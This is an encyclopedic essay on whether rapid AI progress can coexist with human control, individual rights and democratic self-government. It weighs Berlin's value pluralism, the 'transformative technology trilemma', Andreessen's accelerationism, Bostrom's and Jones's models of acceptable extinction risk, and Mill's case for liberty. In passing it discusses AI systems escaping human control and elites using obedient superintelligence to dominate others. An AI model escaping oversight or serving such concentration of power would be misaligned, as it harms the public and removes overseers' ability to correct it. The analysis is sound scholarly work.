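# Whether advancing AI is compatible with human control and democratic values

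## What are the aims, and what would it mean for them to be compatible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems able to do what people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, diagnosing an illness or planning a task. Whether its advance is compatible with human control and democratic values is a question in political philosophy and in AI governance, the study of how societies should direct the technology. The question arises because many people want AI to improve quickly and also want humans to stay in charge of it, individual rights to be secure, and governments to answer to citizens.

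In practice the question is often how fast AI should advance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Daniel Privitera, who directs the KIRA Center, which works on AI risks, wrote in TIME in 2023 that AI could help to cure diseases, raise productivity and slow climate change, but that moving at breakneck speed raises the risk of automated fake news, AI-assisted bioterrorism and systems that escape control. Suppose a developer has a new model that may help chemists find drugs, and a government must decide whether to hold it back for six months while inspectors test it and parliament debates the terms of its use. If the government delays the model, some patients will die waiting for a drug that could have come sooner, but if it doesn't, the model goes into use before anyone outside the company has examined it or had a say. A 2019 report for the Nuffield Foundation,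 a British charity, describes the same trade-off between getting AI's benefits quickly and taking extreme care with advanced systems. In 2026 AI companies and their critics were openly disputing whether to slow down.

### The aims

AI progress means growth in the capabilities and use of AI systems. Advancing AI means trying to cause or speed up this growth. A laboratory that trains a stronger model adds to AI progress, and so does a hospital that adopts a three-year-old diagnostic program. Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

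Human control can mean that people are able to direct, correct and stop AI systems. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) warns that developers may be unable to control highly autonomous systems once these pursue goals nobody wanted. Software was already hard to control, as computer worms have long spread and evaded detection.

Human control can also mean control over where society goes. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud, so officials could evidently stop it. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) that the deskilling and automation of social work remained. The state had lost some control over what kind of welfare service it ran, even though it still controlled the system. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes two standards for democratic control of AI. Under the weak standard, citizens control their own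 government's use of AI: the government discloses its systems, uses them only under properly enacted laws and answers to a supervisor independent of the executive. Under the strong standard, citizens control AI in general, including whether it should be used at all in a field such as child protection.

Humans could have perfect control over AI systems while most people still lacked control over society. If a few individuals owned superhuman AI that always obeyed them, everyone else might have very little say in anything. In an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Bengio calls this "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy".

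Individual rights are protections and freedoms that a person keeps even when overriding them would benefit others more. Democratic self-government means that citizens decide as equals, directly or through accountable representatives, on the matters that shape their common life. Either can exist without much of the other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He wrote that people who prize individual liberty want to curb authority itself and set limits that no ruler may cross, while people who prize self-government want to hold authority themselves. A democracy can therefore suppress freedom without ceasing to be democratic. For example, an elected parliament could reduce privacy by putting facial-recognition cameras on every street with the support of most voters, and self-government would still have worked as intended.

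Much of the argument about these aims draws on two traditions. One is utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, added up over everyone counted. A utilitarian deciding on the six-month delay would estimate the lives an earlier drug would save and the harm inspection would prevent, weight each by its probability, and pick the option with the better total. Rights and elections count only through their effects on people's lives, so they can carry great weight but are not guaranteed to.

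Liberalism is a family of political theories that prioritize individual freedom and require those who hold power to justify it to the people subject to it. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberalism, put the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". (Mill was also a utilitarian, so the traditions overlap.) This burden applies both to restricting AI and to using it to exercise power. A government that forbids a company to train a model restricts someone's freedom and owes a reason. An agency that lets a program decide who receives welfare payments also owes a reason to the applicants it rejects.

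### Four kinds of compatibility

Two aims are logically compatible if some possible world satisfies both. For example, a medical AI could improve every year while the hospital remained able to switch it off. The aims as defined above pass this easy test. They would fail if "advancing AI" meant building systems that no human can overrule, since that definition excludes human control over AI systems.

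Mathematics does rule out some combinations of aims that look compatible. The Nuffield Foundation report notes that an algorithm often cannot satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness together. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, where 50 would reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend. In the first group it then flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend, which is an error rate of 20%. In the second it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend, which is an error rate of 5%. People who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group, and no program can remove this gap while keeping both 80% figures. Even this impossibility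 depends on facts, since it would disappear if the groups reoffended at equal rates or if prediction were perfect.

Practical compatibility is more demanding, because it requires that people can achieve both aims with the technology, money, institutions and time they have now. A committee of the UK House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, object that some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain their diagnoses. A hospital that has only those algorithms must choose between the more accurate diagnosis and one that can be explained. But accuracy and explanation are not inherently incompatible, and researchers have been developing methods that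 provide more of both.

The Nuffield report calls such a case a "dilemma in practice". It distinguishes this from a true dilemma, such as that of Antigone, who could not both bury her brother and obey the king, and from a false one, as when a company that hasn't studied the alternatives announces that privacy must be given up. In a dilemma in practice, people can use the technology now and accept the loss, or wait and pay for research that might remove it, so the question is again one of speed. Bogiatzis-Gibbons responds to the worry that democratic control would stifle innovation by arguing that the public need not guide every technical decision, and that states have balanced technological progress with human flourishing before. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but it is limited evidence about AI, which may change faster than earlier technologies did.

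People can also make aims compatible by ranking them, so that one limits the pursuit of the other. The Nuffield report describes a hypothetical hospital, short of money, that gives a company access to patients' records in exchange for a much better diagnostic tool. If patients have a right to refuse, the hospital may improve diagnosis only as far as their consent allows. Philosophers call this kind of rule a side constraint, meaning a limit on how anyone may pursue a goal, however much they would gain by breaking it. Ranking makes compatibility easy to achieve because it tells the hospital what to do in every case. But if most patients refuse, there is no diagnostic tool, and the people who wanted one are unlikely to consider the two aims reconciled.

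The most hopeful possibility is that the aims support each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) starts from a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin described, which is that political equality, broad inclusion and careful deliberation conflict with one another. Thirty citizens in a room can study a question properly, but they leave out millions of people, few of whom would study it before voting in a referendum. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, might ease this conflict by mediating among many more people than a human chair could. The paper's test case is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground for groups whose members disagree. Researchers have evaluated it in experiments.

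It is still unclear how much this helps outside experiments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that components of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but that nobody has shown they work reliably across deployments. The same technology also permits large-scale deception and concentrates power in those who control it. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) adds conditions, including that people can contest the procedure and that it connects to actual institutions. Even with good software, a panel does little to support self-government if no authority has to respond to its conclusions.

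Public oversight may in turn support AI progress, but so far the case for this rests mostly on argument. Bengio and Privitera suggest that if governments made sure the large general-purpose models were safe, three-person start-ups could build products on them without solving the safety problems themselves. Neither kind of support happens automatically. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that people who want AI to favour democracy and individual rights will have to fight for it (quoted in *One Person, One Bot*, 2025). The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the relation between AI and democracy as a matter of design.

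### Why a trade-off is not yet an incompatibility

If inspection delays an AI system by six months, people lose six months of its benefits. But AI progress and human control can be compatible even when more of one means less of the other, just as a family that spends more on rent has less for food but can usually afford enough of both. Let *p* stand for the amount of AI progress over some period and *c* for the degree of human control. Technology and institutions determine which pairs (*p*, *c*) are attainable. A trade-off at the margin means that, from where society stands, a little more *p* requires giving up a little *c*. Now suppose people need at least *p*\* of progress and *c*\* of control. The aims are incompatible in practice only if no attainable pair has both *p* ≥ *p*\* and *c* ≥ *c*\*.

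Society may also be able to have more of both. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that, in AI, a tension between two values can be a sign of missing research and need not force a choice between them.

This reassurance works only for people who would settle for enough of each aim. Someone who wants as much AI progress as possible has no *p*\*, and would count every month of inspection as a loss. (A utilitarian might not, because utilitarians maximise welfare, and an inspection that averts a disaster may raise the total.) The reassurance also assumes that people can give up control in small amounts and take it back. The case of Kentucky's social workers suggests otherwise, and a series of individually tolerable concessions could take a society below *c*\* before anyone noticed.

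### Berlin's pluralism

Berlin held that real goods can conflict even when nobody has misunderstood them. He traced the idea to his reading of Machiavelli in "On the Pursuit of the Ideal", an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988. A republic on the Roman model needs citizens who are bold and know how to use power, while the Christian virtues include humility and the acceptance of suffering. Machiavelli observed, without condemning those virtues, that people who live by them will not build that republic, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two. Berlin generalised: "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together." His usual example was liberty and equality, since "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs".

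The second part of this doctrine, value pluralism, is that values are incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin thought that no common measure fixes the relative importance of any two values in the abstract, and that no value always takes priority over the rest. If he was right, utilitarians lack the single scale that their sum requires, and a fixed ranking of aims fails as well. On this view, the government has no common measure for weighing earlier treatment against a public say in the case of the drug-finding model, but it still has to decide.

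Value pluralism proves less about AI than talk of goods that cannot live together suggests. Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, reads Berlin as calling two ends incompatible when nobody can have both at their maximum, which leaves room for compromise below it. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, argued that things without a precise common measure can still be better or worse than one another, or roughly on a par. Berlin himself wrote that people can soften collisions and balance claims, that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, and that utilitarian solutions are probably beneficial more often than wrong. He was mainly arguing against the belief in a final harmony, because a person who holds it will accept any sacrifice to reach that harmony. Pluralism therefore gives a reason to expect some loss however a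 society settles the pace of AI, but no reason to think a decent amount of each aim is unattainable.

Conflicts between values make self-government more important. Where calculation cannot settle such a conflict, the Nuffield report recommends inclusive public deliberation and warns against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. Self-government is then both one of the values being weighed and the means by which people weigh them. A society that gives it up for faster progress also loses the ordinary way of revising that choice.

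### The trilemma and the charge of false polarization

Policy debate has its own version of the conflict, which the Collective Intelligence Project calls the "transformative technology trilemma". Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the nonprofit, TIME reported, to work out how ordinary people can have a say in technologies like AI. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched it with a white paper that names three goods: progress (advancing technological capabilities), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). Rival camps assume that they must give up much of one good to get another, and the white paper describes three ways this goes wrong.

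"Capitalist acceleration" sacrifices safety for progress. For-profit firms develop the technology, and the public takes part as consumers and investors. This brings investment and decentralised decisions, but a start-up with gene-editing tools might edit a pathogen with almost no oversight. "Authoritarian technocracy" sacrifices participation for safety. A few companies or states hold the dangerous technology and monitor everyone else. The white paper's examples are China's response to Covid and proposals for global surveillance against catastrophic technologies. Such a regime may coordinate well in an emergency, but it sacrifices privacy, free speech and due process, and its planners lack the information that only the governed have. "Shared stagnation" sacrifices progress for participation. Its supporters use regulation, antitrust law or calls to halt investment. This approach protects privacy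 and spreads wealth and power more widely, but it forgoes medicines, energy and large-scale coordination.

These three goods only partly match the aims defined above. Safety differs from control over AI systems, because a ruler with obedient AI can still do terrible harm. The white paper uses "participation" loosely to include buying and investing, which fall well short of citizens deciding as equals. Individual rights are not one of the three goods, and the paper mentions them mainly as something technocracy harms.

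Bengio and Privitera address the trilemma in their 2023 article. They grant that pursuing any one value alone does damage. Limiting the release of a model's code, for instance, can keep a weapon from terrorists but also leave power with a few companies. But they reject the idea of three mutually exclusive futures. They write that most people care about all three values and that the impression of deep disagreement is largely "false polarization", in which people think their opponents' views are further from their own than they are. They conclude that "we do not have to choose" and offer four policy goals meant to serve all three values.

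The psychological research behind the term is solid, but it comes from American party politics. *False polarization* (Fernbach and Van Boven, 2021) reviews studies in which partisans guess one another's opinions. In surveys from 1960 to 2008, Democrats and Republicans typically perceived a gap between the parties about twice as large as the real one. The paper calls the term somewhat misleading because a real gap exists too. Applying the finding to disputes about AI is an analogy, but a plausible one, because the Collective Intelligence Project's *Building the Field of Democratic AI* describes much the same sorting into camps, with regulators attached to safety, developers to progress and civil society to participation.

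Even if the analogy holds, it does not show whether the aims are compatible. False polarization is a mistake about what other people value, and people who avoid that mistake may still be unable to realise all their values together. A group might want progress, safety and participation equally and still have to choose between inspecting a new model and releasing it early. Berlin remarked that values can clash within a single person, and such a clash cannot come from misjudging an opponent.

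The two sides are closer on compatibility than the word "trilemma" implies. Both are talking about practical compatibility. The Collective Intelligence Project attributes the hard choice to the camps and to poor institutions, and looks for a "fourth path" through better ways of gathering and acting on public values. It also accepts that some trade-offs will remain. Bengio and Privitera say that people can have all three goods if governments adopt the right policies, which governments had yet to do. Their plan also involves ranking the goods. Only certified laboratories would train the next generation of general models, and they allow that a temporary global pause on some development may become necessary. They would contradict Berlin only if they meant that people can have every good in full, which their proposals don't require.

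A claim about conditions can become less convincing when those conditions change. Bengio later wrote in TIME that companies were racing to make their models more able to act autonomously, and that their common stated goal was to build agents that could surpass and replace humans. The Collective Intelligence Project, in its Mozilla Data Collective profile, now describes frontier AI as "advancing faster than our ability to govern" it.

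## Why do some people hold that welfare requires advancing AI quickly?

Frontier AI is advancing faster than governments' ability to oversee it, but some people think slowing it down is the greater danger because delay would postpone cures and wealth that AI could bring. If they are right, each month a government spends inspecting a model or debating its use may lead to preventable deaths, and a society that cares about welfare should keep these delays short.

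### Techno-optimism and effective accelerationism

The investor Marc Andreessen makes the best-known popular case for this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that everything good comes from economic growth, and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. He wants markets to direct technology, because knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner can collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society.

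Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He expects it to prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics, and concludes that more people will die if it is slowed down. He calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) among the slogans of a campaign against technology. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies. In January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

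The manifesto has close ties to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that took shape in 2022 around a few pseudonymous writers. Andreessen put two of them at the top of his list of "patron saints". One turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement wants unrestricted development of AI. Its members generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, and think that if it isn't, many AI systems competing in a market would contain it better than regulators could.

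Only part of this reasoning is utilitarian. Andreessen's line about murder roughly implies that letting someone die is as bad as killing them, and a utilitarian can agree. But a utilitarian would also count the deaths that haste might cause, which Andreessen leaves out. Nordhaus's figure doesn't account for them either, because it describes how creators and the public share a technology's value, and a technology can also harm people who neither made it nor bought it. Some of Andreessen's other values have little to do with total welfare. He praises courage, ambition and "flourishing through excellence", which he would presumably still want if a more timid society turned out to be happier. Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Using more energy can improve people's lives, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

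Some economists also dispute the step from growth to welfare. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who are post-growth economists and oppose pursuing GDP growth as a goal in rich countries, argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. They also argue that accelerationists trust markets blindly and neglect social innovation. The objection about income applies less to better medicine than to more consumption, because someone with plenty still loses a great deal by dying at sixty. The most careful argument for speed therefore rests on preventing deaths, and it counts the deaths that haste would cause as well as those from delay.

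### Bostrom's surgery analogy

That argument comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will probably die within months, and success would bring many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on the odds, how much the patient values later years, and whether a better surgeon may become available.

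The analogy depends on whose interests count. Only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter on a person-affecting view, while an impersonal view includes everyone who might ever live, even people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for this paper. Every living person resembles the heart patient, because they will all die of something, but humanity as a whole does not, because new generations replace the old.

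Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) · 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

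The general condition also allows for differences in how good life is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. Average remaining life is 1 divided by the death rate, so the fraction compares the quality-weighted years of life people can expect without superintelligence with those they can expect if it succeeds. At equal quality the fraction is 40/1,400, or about 3%, which puts the highest worthwhile risk at 97.1%. If life afterwards were twice as good, that limit would rise only to 98.6%. But if superintelligence extended average remaining life to only 60 years, with quality unchanged, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence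 would end ageing.

### When waiting pays

Developers can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom models this by adding up the years people live before the launch and the years they can expect after it:

*E*(*t*) = 40 · (1 − *S*) + *S* · (1 − *P*) · 1,400

*E*(*t*) is the average number of years that people alive now can expect to live if the launch comes in *t* years. *S* is the share of them still alive by then, which at a yearly death rate of 1/40 is *e* raised to the power −*t*/40. *P* is the risk that everyone dies at launch. Suppose this risk is 10% today, and safety work could cut it to 5% in two years and 2% in ten.

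| Launch | Still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 10% | 1,260 |
| In 2 years | 95% | 5% | 1,267 |
| In 10 years | 78% | 2% | 1,077 |

Waiting two years is slightly better than launching now. About 5% of people die during the wait, but the risk to everyone else falls by five percentage points, and those who die still live for part of the two years. The wait would not be worthwhile if it reduced the risk only to 6%. Waiting ten years is much worse, because 22% of people die first. Even if ten years of research removed the risk, people could expect to live only about 1,099 years.

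These results depend heavily on the constant death rate. At 1/40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to only 62 million a year. Most people die late in life, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses few members at first. A rate of 0.75% a year fits the actual number of deaths. At that rate, launching now would still give 1,260 years, but waiting two years would give about 1,312 and waiting ten years about 1,282. The ten-year figure is somewhat too high, since today's population would die faster as it aged. Even so, the model as Bostrom sets it up probably overstates the harm of waiting a few years.

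How long to wait also depends on how fast safety research progresses, and long waits make sense only when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With a starting risk of 50% and the original death rates, if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is about nine years if research removes 5% a year, about four at 50%, and less than two at 90%, because most of the risk is soon removed. In the nine-year case, the risk of universal death at launch is still 32%.

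### Discounting, risk aversion and priority to the worse off

The calculation so far counts a year of life the same whenever someone lives it. If people care less about the distant future, the extra years that a successful launch could bring are worth less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years about as much as 18. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking then drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting therefore usually favours a later launch. It can favour an earlier one if life after a successful launch would be far better, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

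Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom models this risk aversion by making each extra year of life add slightly less value than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics studies. A life of 1,400 years then counts as about 14 times as valuable as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times. With this adjustment, the best time to launch comes later and fewer cases favour launching immediately, but the changes are moderate.

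Giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier AI launch, because people who are old or sick may not survive until a later one, and people with hard lives have less to lose from a failed one. But if 70 years or so make a full life and further years add little, the young would have the most to lose, and the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view of a full life because he thinks very old age looks unattractive mainly due to the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

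### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time it takes to build a system capable of superintelligence from any pause between building it and releasing it. Before the system exists, safety researchers have to practise on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test the system itself under confinement and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year, before the easier problems run out.

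If this is right, a month of waiting adds the most safety just after developers have built the system. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of a few months or years at that stage. In some, it also includes speeding up beforehand to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers what developers should do if they don't know how dangerous their system is. In this version, the initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing a test. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't.

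The recommendation assumes that there will be a windfall and that developers will actually pause. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a windfall but has no measurements of one, since nobody has yet reached that stage. Developers who hurry to build the system and then release it at once, perhaps because a rival is close behind, take on the extra risk without doing the safety work that was supposed to justify it. Bostrom makes a similar point about testing, which is useful only if those in charge will base their decisions on the results. His argument for speed therefore requires a good deal of human control, meaning that people are able and willing to stop.

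### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom had earlier argued for very different priorities, concluding in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. Taking the impersonal view, he observed that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support an enormous number of people, so even a second's delay in getting there forgoes a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay wastes only a small part of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million is 1% of a billion.

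By that standard, the ten-year wait in the table above is easily the best option, because it leaves a 2% risk of extinction, compared with 5% or 10% for the others. Whether we count only existing people or all possible people can therefore matter more than any disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and the welfare argument for haste is strongest if we count only existing people. This is a problem for Andreessen, who hopes for 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets, because a utilitarian who counts those possible people should care far more about avoiding extinction than about speed.

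The impersonal view favours waiting only up to a point, because humanity could destroy itself by other means in the meantime. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the right time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than another year of other dangers would lower it. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster growth may improve humanity's long-run chances by making it rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. Both arguments give a reason to hurry that does not depend on the deaths of people now alive, but only where hurrying lowers the total risk of extinction.

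### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Bostrom's 2026 results depend mainly on longer life, but much of the popular case for AI is about prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asked how large a risk of extinction prosperity could justify. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figures for illustration. Under these assumptions, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption, below that threshold, since economists value it at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

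As people become richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how steeply the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that value falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio of the value of life to consumption is only 5. The ratio in the United States is already higher than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

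In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what AI would bring. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year, death rate unchanged | Unlimited consumption, death rate unchanged | Growth of 10% a year, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
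| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life, so even unlimited wealth adds little for people who are already fairly rich. Longer lives have no such limit in the model. Jones explains that a lower death rate is in the same units as extinction risk, since both are chances of dying, which is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so sharply. Jones notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. If that's right, growth alone is a weak reason to risk extinction, and Andreessen's case has to depend on the lives AI would save, as Bostrom's does.

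Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. His planner counts future people as well as living ones but gives later years less weight. If later years count for nearly as much as the present and AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, much as in "Astronomical Waste". Yet if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow for pausing. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause is best in some cases.

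### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also sets aside the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that the world is a simulation, and other matters he considers relevant but hard to handle. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while the paper still encourages people to rush. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract, evaluative framework and conclusions, but the sentence about surgery, which people are likely to quote, does not mention it.

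Häggström's other main complaint is that the model counts people's wellbeing but leaves out most of what they want. He guesses that an average person, asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd. He cites no survey to support this. But if he is right, a planner who launched AI based on these calculations would be overruling people for their own good. Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions their consent.

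When Bostrom posted the paper online, several readers raised the related objection that living people want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for family. He thinks people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by others who would hurry for their parents' sake. That may be true of concern for relatives, but the wish for humanity to continue has no obvious counterpart among the reasons to hurry. Bostrom answered that this wish belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view.

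Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the case above with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, living people do best by waiting about nine years, and can then expect 774 years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 32% to about 16%.

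Some readers rejected the person-affecting view because it is indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive does well. Bostrom answered that he treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which ethical theories have seats according to how plausible they are, and not as his overall position. He added that the view is closer to actual policy than the impersonal alternative, because governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. This is a reasonable defence of studying the view, though what governments do is weak evidence of what they ought to do.

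Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people for the benefit of the other 3%, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The 97% chance seems even worse, since the surviving 3% could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology proceed is not. Here he appeals to something other than expected years of life, which implies that they can't settle the matter alone. Jones grants in his own paper that many people regard a 10% chance of extinction as different from the death of 10% of the population, and that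 this could lower the acceptable risk.

Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait optimal, but noted that it has been slow. He suggests in the paper that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years by other means, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might make sense. AI short of superintelligence might help to achieve that reduction, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

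Bostrom's models have only two outcomes, universal death and a long life for everyone, and this is the omission that matters most for human control and democracy. One reader proposed a third outcome, in which a few powerful people control the superintelligence and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. Bostrom's condition cannot represent this directly, because it assumes that life after a successful launch has positive quality. If a successful launch were equally likely to bring 1,400 years like the present or 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a present year is good, the average value of *q*₁ would be zero and launching would not be worth any risk. How good those extra years would be depends partly on who controls the technology and whether anyone can remove them from power.

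## Does concern for welfare also give reasons to protect rights and democracy?

Utilitarians have to consider political institutions as well as when to launch advanced AI, and many have defended rights and elections as means to welfare. Philosophers call this kind of argument instrumental. Its strength depends on the evidence that rights and elections improve welfare.

### Mill's case for liberty and self-rule

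John Stuart Mill made the classic version of the argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He defended freedom by its effects on welfare, which he took to include the development of people's abilities, and not by appeal to abstract rights.

Mill first argued in *On Liberty* that nobody cares about a person's well-being as much as that person does, except someone strongly attached to them, and that even "the most ordinary man or woman" knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A government that overrules adults for their own good will therefore often misjudge what is good for them.

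Mill extended the point to whole classes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Most British workers could not vote at the time. Mill thought members of Parliament sincerely wanted to help them, yet when workers went on strike, almost every leading member believed the employers were entirely right. Rulers can overlook the interests of people without a vote even when they mean well. An agency that uses a program to detect welfare fraud could make the same mistake, because a claimant who wrongly loses benefits notices immediately, while officials may see only that spending has fallen.

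AI could weaken this argument. A system with records of what someone buys, reads and says might eventually be better than that person at predicting what will make them happy. But whoever runs the system would still need a reason to use it for people's benefit, and elections provide one.

Mill also argued that people need open debate as well as experience to correct their mistakes, because they have to discuss what the experience means. An opinion that a government silences may be true, or partly true, and people who never hear an accepted view challenged forget the reasons for it.

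His third argument was that self-rule develops people's abilities. Mill imagined a despot who governs perfectly. Because the subjects would have no say in public affairs, they would have little reason to think about them, and he expected their intelligence and concern for others to shrink. Jury service and parish office, by contrast, taught ordinary people to weigh interests other than their own. Mill considered the perfect despot practically impossible, partly because even a king has only 24 hours in a day to supervise a country. An advanced AI system might not have that limit, but his worry about passive subjects would still apply.

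### Do inclusive groups decide better?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore extended the point about error in *Democratic Reason* (2012), arguing that the many tend to make better decisions than the few. A group's success depends on how able its members are and on how differently they approach a problem. Nobody knows in advance whose perspective the next political problem will require, so she thinks it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample when there are too many people to deliberate together.

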